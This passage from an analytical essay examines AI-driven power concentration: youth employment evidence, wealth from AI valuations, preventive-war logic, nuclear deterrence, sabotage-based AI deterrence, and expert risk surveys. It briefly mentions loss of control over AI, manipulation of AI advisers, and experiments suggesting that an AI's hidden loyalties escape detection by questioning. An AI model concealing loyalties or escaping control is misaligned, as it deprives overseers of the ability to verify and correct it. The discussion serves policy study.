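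Individual shareholdings would spread control more widely, especially if the shares carried votes. People would also need to hold on to their shares, because anyone who sold them in a bad year might have no wages to buy more. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that governments might have to limit how quickly people can spend their capital. They also propose making it easier for small investors to pool their money and for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers and artists bargain together over the use of their work in AI, which would give them another source of income. That would work only while AI companies still needed new information from people.

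Each of these policies needs a government willing to adopt it and able to enforce it against the richest people. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would be easier after full automation, because democracies would no longer need to reward hard work and voters regard inherited income as less deserved than wages. But they also recognise that the rich might steer policy and that a state with robot soldiers could ignore its citizens. A government can repeal a tax, limit a public fund's payments to its own supporters, or pass a law cancelling the votes attached to shares.

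*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI research accelerates. While several companies and countries could still win, each has a reason to agree to split the gains, as insurance against losing. Once the winner is clear, it has much less reason to agree.

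## Do today's data show rising inequality from AI?

Today's data can show whether the mechanisms from the previous section have started to operate, but not how far superintelligence would take them. Even rising wages wouldn't rule out a later collapse like the one Korinek and Suh model. Economists can now check whether employers hire fewer people for work that AI can do, and whether income and wealth are moving towards the owners of AI. So far they have learned much more about hiring. In several countries, young people's employment is weakening in the occupations where AI is most useful, though AI may be only part of the reason.

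### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. The economists followed a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could take over.

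Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). About half of that gap comes from growth in the other jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

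A large effect on one age group can barely show in total employment. The two most exposed groups had 57% of the young workers in 2022. If employment in those groups had kept pace, these firms would have had about 12% more workers aged 22 to 25. But that age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the missing jobs are only about 1% of all employment.

Firms produced the gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in highly exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed occupations. The change is easy to miss because layoff counts don't include young people who were never hired. Base pay has barely diverged, but the payroll figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

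Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on requests to its model Claude, which distinguish handing over a task (automation) from getting help with it. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was 8 to 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation. Among workers aged 41 to 49, growth was slightly faster where AI mostly helped people. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because it is hard to see why interest rates or remote work would produce that pattern by age.

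### Is AI the cause?

When the first version of the study came out in 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The two explanations are hard to separate by timing, because American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 18 percentage points between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations, whether or not they controlled for interest rates. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. However, their measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

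A more serious difficulty is that the exposed occupations were already declining relative to the others before ChatGPT was released. They boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, but had lost all of that by November 2022. They have lost about 17 more since. The decline was roughly 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release, so there is no sign that it sped up. The argument that AI caused the later decline depends on the plausible assumption that the earlier one was a return to normal and would have stopped in late 2022 without AI.

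Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation changes the result most. It cuts the gap from 18 points to 9, and in a second sample from 19 points to 6, a gap small enough to be due to chance. It is unclear whether this is evidence against AI as the cause. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the control correctly removes an effect that AI didn't cause. But language models are especially good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, so the control may instead remove part of AI's effect.

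Remote work is another possible explanation for the fall in junior hiring, since firms may be reluctant to hire beginners when nobody will be in the office to train them. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in four English-speaking countries. AI exposure and remote work each predicted the fall when studied separately. When the researchers analysed them together, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI largely disappeared.

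The Stanford group followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as it could on the ADP data and still found an effect of AI exposure. Lambert and Schindler had used online professional profiles and job adverts instead, and the two teams defined "junior" differently. Neither team can easily separate the effects of AI exposure and remote work, because the same jobs tend to have both. The more of a job people can do remotely, the easier it is to automate (Journal du Net, *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA*, 2026). The most informative jobs are therefore those with high exposure that people do on site, such as bank teller and receptionist. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed on-site jobs too, which remote work can't easily explain.

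The 19% calls for caution mainly because a national survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed by about 13 points in the ADP sample, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Perhaps large firms have cut junior hiring and smaller firms have hired some of those workers instead. The survey comparison stops in 2024, and the ADP gap has grown since then. Overall, the US evidence makes it likely that something is wrong in the entry-level market for exposed work, and moderately likely that AI is contributing, but it doesn't establish how much.

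### Why other countries' results differ

France looks similar to the United States in the American study, both in how firms are adjusting and in the lack of any general loss of jobs. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment.

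Statistics Canada and the Bank of Canada seem to disagree about AI's effect on employment. According to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*, a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, which also occurred in jobs with little exposure to AI. The agency's earlier *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find work. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, with almost no difference in how often people lost or left their jobs.

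Both Canadian findings could be true. Statistics Canada was trying to explain a fall in hiring that affected young people generally, and a cause limited to exposed jobs is unlikely to explain a fall that broad. The central bank looked at workers who had already lost their jobs and compared their chances by occupation. Youth hiring can be weak for ordinary reasons while people whose skills AI can imitate also face a growing problem. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes something like this in Sweden. It attributes the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weaker economy, but finds that young people are losing ground to older ones in the fields closest to AI.

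Norway is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that AI is destroying junior jobs. Any such effect should appear there early, because 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe and well above the EU average of 15%. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers compared young people in more and less exposed occupations before and after AI became widely available. Using three methods, they found no evidence that young workers were especially vulnerable, though one of the researchers acknowledged a slight tendency in the figures. However, a worker who uses AI to draft emails counts as a user in the same way as one whose employer has automated half the department, so a high rate of use is weak evidence of whether AI is replacing anyone.

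Studies of the youth labour market could also give different impressions of the same economy depending on whether they start at age 22, include people up to 29 or cover teenagers. In the euro area, unemployment among 25- to 29-year-olds was 8.9% in early 2023 and 9.0% three years later, according to the ECB (2026), and employment growth in that age group has recently picked up. Employment growth for young workers overall has turned negative.

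### Who is getting the money?

A fall in junior jobs doesn't necessarily raise income inequality. Occupations exposed to AI pay more than average, so if a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a less exposed, worse-paid job, pay among young people might become slightly more equal for a while. But the gap between generations would widen, and the harm to the graduate would last if they never got the experience that now seems to protect older workers.

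The labour share is a more direct test of whether income is moving to owners, but it isn't sensitive enough yet to detect a shift caused by AI. The United States produces over $30 trillion a year, so even $300 billion of additional AI profits would reduce workers' share by only about one percentage point if it all came at their expense. The American labour share was also falling long before ChatGPT, and it moves with the business cycle, so a further fall wouldn't necessarily be due to AI. Income could also be shifting to AI companies even if the labour share stayed stable.

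Surveys of firms suggest that most of the financial gains from AI are still to come. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions such as administration, but productivity gains were still limited. Over the next three years, the firms expected larger gains, a moderately negative effect on employment and no significant fall in their prices. If they are right about prices, little of the benefit will go directly to customers, and most will go to profits or the wages of the remaining staff. But the firms may be underestimating how much competitors, whose costs will also fall, will push prices down.

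DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury, likewise concludes that AI adoption is too modest and too recent to determine its total effect on employment. The first redundancies that employers attribute to AI are mainly in finance and information technology. These attributions call for some scepticism, because an employer that is cutting jobs anyway may prefer to blame AI rather than admit that sales are falling.

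Wealth can change much sooner than income, because investors pay now for profits they expect later. In September, for example, Anthropic sought a valuation of over $2 trillion. To give investors a 5% return on that sum, the company would eventually have to earn about $100 billion a year. If it never does, much of the new wealth will disappear without having come from anyone's wages.

While such valuations last, they benefit people who already own a lot. The Federal Reserve estimates that in recent years the richest tenth of American households have held roughly 87% of the shares that households own. If American households owned all of a $2 trillion company in those proportions, it would be worth about $130,000 to each household in the top tenth and about $2,000 to each of the others. Real ownership of a private AI company is probably more unequal, because founders, employees and large investors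 hold most of the shares, although some of the investors are pension funds and foreign institutions. Rising valuations are the clearest way AI is already likely to widen gaps in wealth, but they depend mostly on expectations of future profits.

### Gaps between countries

Norway's lead over the rest of Europe shows that AI use can vary widely even among rich countries. The differences within a country are just as large. Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* puts use at 35.9% of all workers in the year to March 2026, but 65.6% in professional, scientific and technical services. A country with few such jobs will probably use AI less, however cheap the tools are.

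Poorer countries may lose less from automation at first. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income ones. These figures include both the jobs that AI would improve and those it would replace, so poorer countries face less disruption but also stand to gain less.

Ownership of AI is more concentrated than its use. Three American companies control most of the world's AI compute, so when a firm in Nairobi or Lyon pays for AI services, part of the money usually goes to American shareholders. The firm's workers and customers may still gain much more than it pays, but the income from owning AI goes mostly abroad, where the firm's government can't easily tax it. The larger threat to poor countries is that cheap labour will stop attracting foreign investment, as Trammell and Patel describe. None of the employment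 studies above tests this, because they all cover rich countries.

### Does AI help weaker workers catch up?

Some of the best experiments point towards less inequality between workers. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents improved most, while the best agents gained little and the quality of their work fell slightly. In a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants who started below average improved by 43% on tasks suited to AI, compared with 17% for the rest.

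AI seems to give beginners some of what experts know, at a price almost anyone can afford. Several companies offer free versions of their chatbots, and the only costs of running an open-weight model are hardware and electricity. A small firm without a lawyer or a programmer may gain more from AI than a large one that already employs both.

But these experiments measured people who already had a job and used AI in it. An employer who finds that AI makes a beginner nearly as good as an expert may conclude that it needs fewer beginners, especially once AI can answer customers by itself. Charts published by SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, show that customer service is one of the occupations in which employment of young Americans has fallen since 2022, while employment of older workers has held steady or grown. AI can therefore make a firm's employees more equal in performance while widening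 the gap between them and the people it no longer hires.

The difference between automation and assistance in the Claude data supports this, as does a result about education in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment in the more exposed jobs has fallen behind for people up to the age of 30, not only for the youngest. Experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates, which is the opposite of what one would expect if AI mainly helped weaker workers.

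Nobody has yet run a study like the customer-support one on AI agents that complete whole jobs on their own. The distribution of gains could change considerably if the main skill becomes choosing work for AI and judging the results, because that rewards people who already understand the job well.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The rival accounts of falling junior employment make different predictions, some of which economists can already check.

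| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| AI is doing entry-level work | The gap keeps growing, most of all where AI completes tasks by itself |
| High interest rates | The gap closes some time after rates fall |
| Remote work | The gap is as large in remote jobs with little AI exposure, and absent from exposed jobs on site |
| Pandemic damage to education | Young people with strong skills do as well as they used to |
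| A weak economy | Youth hiring recovers in exposed and other jobs alike |

The American gap has widened for years after interest rates peaked, which counts against the interest-rate explanation. Predictions about remote work have had mixed results, and economists lack good data on the skills of individual recruits. A strong recovery would be especially informative. If firms started hiring again everywhere except in junior jobs exposed to AI, it would be hard to blame the economy.

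Comparing firms that adopt AI with similar firms that don't would be a more direct test, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn of two problems. Firms choose whether to adopt, and fast-growing ones may adopt sooner, which would make AI look good for jobs. Other firms may stop hiring because they expect to adopt AI later, which would reduce hiring among the firms without AI and hide its effect. Records of when each department began using an AI agent, matched to its hiring and payroll, would help with both problems.

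To measure inequality itself, researchers would need to follow people as well as jobs. This would show whether people who miss a first job in an occupation exposed to AI earn as much as their peers five years later, or whether the damage compounds. Researchers would also need data on total pay, including bonuses and shares, and on who owns private AI companies, because a study limited to base salaries could miss most of the money.

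## Would it make war between states more likely?

Superintelligence could make war more likely before anyone builds it, because a state that expects a rival to get it first might start a preventive war while the two are still evenly matched. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two examples from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, so fear of a rising rival doesn't always lead to war.

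### The logic of fighting early

In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is so wasteful. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it won. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4, to each state, so both would be better off with any deal that gave each more than 0.4.

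Such a deal can fail if the balance of power is about to shift. Suppose one state is close to an AI breakthrough that would leave its rival expecting only 0.1. The rival gets 0.4 by fighting now and 0.1 by waiting, so it is better off fighting. The rising state would prefer to avoid a war and could promise to keep offering at least 0.4. But it would have no reason to keep that promise after the breakthrough, and nobody could force it to. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

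If the losses from war equalled 60% of the stakes, as they might in a nuclear war, fighting would be worth −0.1 and the weaker state would do better to wait. The choice also depends on how likely the breakthrough is. Suppose the weaker state would keep half of the stakes without one. If the chance of a breakthrough is q, waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.4q, so even the less damaging war is better than waiting only if q is above 25%. Rendall and colleagues doubt that policymakers believe in superintelligence that strongly, and expect many to dismiss it as science fiction.

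They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the superpowers: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. Reducing one danger can increase another. A government that skips safety tests to stay ahead is more likely to lose control of its AI, and its rival has more reason to attack if that government seems about to win. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set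 the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

A race could also lead to war because neither side knows how strong the other is. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but tests of AI are imprecise and often misleading. If two states each believe they have a 70% chance of winning everything in dispute, and that war would do them damage equal to 10% of its value, each expects fighting to be worth 60% of the total. Neither would accept less in a settlement, and no settlement can give both that much. Secret cyberattacks could cause such overconfidence, since a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its military systems.

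Faster weapons would leave less time to think in a crisis, which might tempt governments to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, and Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Several governments have given assurances that they won't let AI make this decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders have their own reasons to keep control. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch, and authoritarian rulers dislike handing important decisions to anyone else.

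This argument is convincing about the launch order but less so about the advice that precedes it. A leader could keep the final decision and still depend on an AI's summary of what the enemy was doing, with no time to check it. An enemy might manipulate that AI, or the AI might misread a situation that people would understand. Erskine and Miller (2026) are concerned that existing AI systems will increasingly influence governments' decisions to use force.

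Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. A race to build superintelligence would make Taiwan's chip factories more valuable to control, or to deny to the other side. This could increase the risk of war even if no one ever built it, since governments would only need to believe that chips would decide the race.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

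A state that could still destroy its rival's cities would lose much less from the rival's breakthrough. If it could expect 0.4 after the breakthrough instead of 0.1, it would gain nothing even from the less destructive war. The case for preventive war therefore depends heavily on whether AI could make nuclear weapons useless.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country having enough weapons left after a surprise attack to hit back, so countries hide some of them on submarines and mobile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could locate the submarines and launchers, or design a defence that stopped incoming missiles. Neither method would have to be perfect, because a missile shield might stop the few weapons that survived a first strike.

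In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that countermeasures would keep working. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment, without ever having tested the whole operation. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all if the results were independent. They might not be independent, because a sensor that could find one submarine might find the whole fleet, and a single fault in the sensor might hide all of it.

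Defenders would have many ways to respond:

- They could use decoys and choose routes at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict.
- They could disconnect command systems from outside networks.
- They could move missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Baikal, where enemy navies can't follow.
- They could use weapons that a missile shield can't stop. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence, and a desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory.

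If Fearon is right, there is also a limit to what a country could gain by outgrowing everyone else economically. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* similarly argues that the United States can't simply coerce Russia despite being 15 times as rich. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would be much more exposed. Fearon guesses that AI would help defenders more than attackers in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground, but he is less sure of this than of his nuclear argument.

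Critics doubt that defenders could adapt fast enough. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that an attacker with better AI could overcome countermeasures faster than the defender could produce them. The essay estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm its rival. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) also rejects the idea that deterrence is safe no matter how large the AI gap becomes.

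That estimate supports Fearon's argument if leads stay as short as they are now, because a rival a few months behind would have similar AI for most of the two to five years. But if an intelligence explosion made the lead much larger, the weaker state's deterrent might lose its value over several years while the state could still use it, and a preventive attack would be most tempting then.

Rendall and colleagues are less willing than Fearon to predict what superintelligence couldn't do. They suggest that people wondering whether it could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it isn't evidence that a disarming attack would succeed or fail.

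Mistaken beliefs could cause a war even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that leaders' expectations about AI affect stability more than its actual capabilities do. A leader who wrongly thought the country's submarines would soon be detectable might put weapons on higher alert or fire first in a crisis. Conversely, Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* expects little pressure for preventive attacks if policymakers accept that the military advantage of developing AGI first is smaller than it seems.

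### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states could prevent one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because data centres are fairly easy to spy on and hard to defend. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

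The attacks would escalate in stages. A state would begin by spying, then secretly tamper with training, and then launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. If these failed, it might fire missiles at the data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain these stages to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

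Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails in several ways.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Progress that has no obvious threshold |
| Can the other side see it? | Usually in time to respond | Perhaps not, if the project is hidden |
| Is it clear who attacked? | Usually | Often not, in a cyberattack |
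| Effect of the response | Devastation | A delay of unknown length |

Detection may be easier than the table suggests, at least for now. The most advanced AI needs huge data centres, and Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* argues that American companies probably can't keep their technical progress secret from Chinese intelligence. But a state can know that a data centre exists without knowing what its AI can do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that Hendrycks and colleagues underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress reliably. Inspections would help, but MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a commentary from an AI safety institute, finds the argument for them circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make states accept inspections, but without inspections nobody knows which projects to threaten.

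Setting a threshold is harder still. Hendrycks has suggested acting when a rival has thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, a stage he expects to last for months. MIRI thinks that this leaves almost no margin for error, and that a state could approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. The share of Anthropic's research that AI did with only high-level supervision rose steeply between March and August, but there was no obvious moment to intervene. Delaney replies that a vague threshold can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility makes it more careful.

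It is also unclear how much damage sabotage would do. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can usually go back to one saved before the attack. The Stuxnet computer worm, the best-known sabotage of this kind, probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI concludes that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it, and that a delay won't deter a state that hopes to dominate the world.

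Sabotage that only delays the leader could still prevent a monopoly. If the leader is three months ahead and sabotage delays it by six, the follower can overtake it. But if the leader sabotages the follower equally well, both lose six months and the gap stays the same.

Escalation is the most serious problem. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a state values nuclear war at −0.1, being overtaken at 0.1 and staying level at 0.5. It is considering sabotage that has a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war. If no war follows, the state is equally likely to stay level or be overtaken. The gamble is worth 0.22, more than twice as much as doing nothing, so a state that would never choose nuclear war might still take a one-in-five chance of causing one. If its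 leaders thought the losses from such a war would be five times whatever was at stake, the gamble would be worth −0.66 and they would hold back.

Delaney has estimated how likely the arrangement is to work, assuming that the United States leads:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence;
- a 60% chance that it would then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months;
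- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

Together these give about 25%. The individual numbers are guesses, but separating them shows that the proposal can fail at three points, and failure at the last could mean a major war. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. If they are right, states may resort to sabotage whether or not they adopt it as a policy, which is a good reason to agree on limits early.

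Researchers at RAND have proposed alternatives that rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry better able to survive an attack, so that rivals gain less from attacking it. This conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which works only while data centres remain vulnerable. Rivals have less reason to try a small cyberattack on a well-protected project, but if they still feel threatened by it, they may turn to missiles sooner.

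### What war games have shown

Since nobody has experienced a crisis over superintelligence, researchers have simulated some. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through an acute crisis and asks how the United States should respond. In a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four times, participants played a committee of the president's most senior security officials. Girven reports that RAND ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times over a year, in two-hour sessions that add up to more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per session.

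MIRI's commentary on other exercises, including one based on *AI 2027*, reports that the teams playing China and the United States commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed down but continued. The writer had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or missile strikes stopped AI development, though the number of games was small.

These games suggest that covert sabotage is an obvious move for people in that position, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. They are weak evidence that real sabotage would only cause delays, because the organisers of a game decide how much damage each attack does. Players also know that nobody will die if they escalate. RAND's scenarios begin once a crisis has started, so they can't show how often crises would occur. Such exercises are more useful for finding out which options officials overlook and which decisions they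 can't agree on. The think tank CNAS (2026) recommends holding one on what might lead the United States to block a Chinese AGI project, and how it would do so.

### Is China racing?

The evidence of racing to superintelligence is stronger for the United States than for China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to it.

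Mueller suggests that China may prefer to be a "fast follower" that lets American companies do the expensive research, then copies the results and puts them to better use. A preventive attack would make little sense under this strategy, because it would destroy research that China hoped to steal. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the contest to a marathon to spread AI through the economy, not a sprint to AGI. Chinese companies tend to publish their models' weights, which is more consistent with these accounts than with a secret national project, although Moonshot also had a commercial reason to publish because it was short of computing power.

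China could still join a race. Its government could hide a project or change its mind, and its best companies are only months behind. The United States could also give China a reason to start by speeding up in the belief that China is already racing. Rendall and colleagues therefore want the United States to avoid provoking a race.

### Could AI make relations more stable?

In the opening essay of the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states have to guess what their rivals can do. She therefore prefers fast progress that everyone can observe. Advanced AI might then help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement, and so avoid wars that neither side wants. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous because it makes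 companies cut corners. He notes that companies used to hold some finished models back for many months, but now typically give outside testers a few days or weeks. Kreps's argument requires progress to be both fast and open, but a close race gives each side a reason to hide its progress.

AI could also help monitor agreements. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI inspector that examines a data centre's code on site and reports only whether the project follows the rules. Brundage suggests requiring countries to account for how they use their large stocks of chips. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, explain that ordinary arms control would struggle because civilian and military AI are often identical, so checking one exposes secrets about the other. An AI inspector might solve this if both governments trusted it and neither could tamper with it.

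Better information would prevent wars that start because both sides expect to win, but it wouldn't solve the commitment problem. In the earlier example, a state that thinks its rival has a 20% chance of a breakthrough will wait. If monitoring shows that the breakthrough is certain, the state gains by fighting, unless war would do it too much harm. Monitoring therefore reassures a state only when it shows that the rival is holding back or couldn't use its advantage.

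Rendall and colleagues mention that AI might one day help states make binding promises. Delaney considers one version, in which the United States would train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. The United States might not want to limit itself like this. China would also need to verify the training, and Lamerton and Roger's experiments with hidden loyalties suggest that it couldn't do so just by questioning the AI.

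## How probable do specialists think extreme concentration is?

Three recent estimates put the chance of some serious AI-driven concentration of power at between 10% and 23%. They can't be compared directly, because each concerns a different event over a different period. One comes from a survey of 272 experts about harm by 2030. The others are judgements by two researchers who publish with Forethought, one about the seizure of a state and one about control of humanity's whole future.

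### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The method should remove disagreements that come from misreading a question, and anonymity makes it harder to defer to famous colleagues.

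Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. Some volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people who were invited directly or nominated by colleagues, 20% completed the survey. Participants rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, so each of the 24 risks received between 34 and 163 ratings.

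For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and again on the assumption that they would adopt pragmatic, cost-effective ones. These are the five risks with the highest expected severity:

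| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Same, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

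The order within this group means little, because the severity scores are almost identical and the 95% confidence interval for power centralisation, 12% to 25%, contains the averages for all the others. But all participants also chose the three risks that worried them most, which could include risks outside their field. Power centralisation was picked by 23.5% of them, compared with the 12.5% expected from random choices. Only weapons and cyberattacks were picked more often, at 26.8%.

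The 18% estimate covers harms much less severe than a dictatorship. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". An expert who expected a few AI companies to overcharge their customers by $100 billion, about a third of 1% of annual US output, could therefore have called it a catastrophe without expecting anyone to lose the vote. Saeri and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong in the same category as 100 million deaths rather than one million.

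The survey's other answers also suggest that the threshold for a catastrophe was low, or that participants assigned too much probability to it. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way because catastrophes are probably correlated, and the categories overlap, so one event could be counted several times.

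Forecasting tournaments have given much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35%, for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people by 2030. That high threshold probably explains much of the difference. But specialists in a danger tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues. I therefore expect 18% is too high even for the event it refers to, though superforecasters have a record of underestimating AI.

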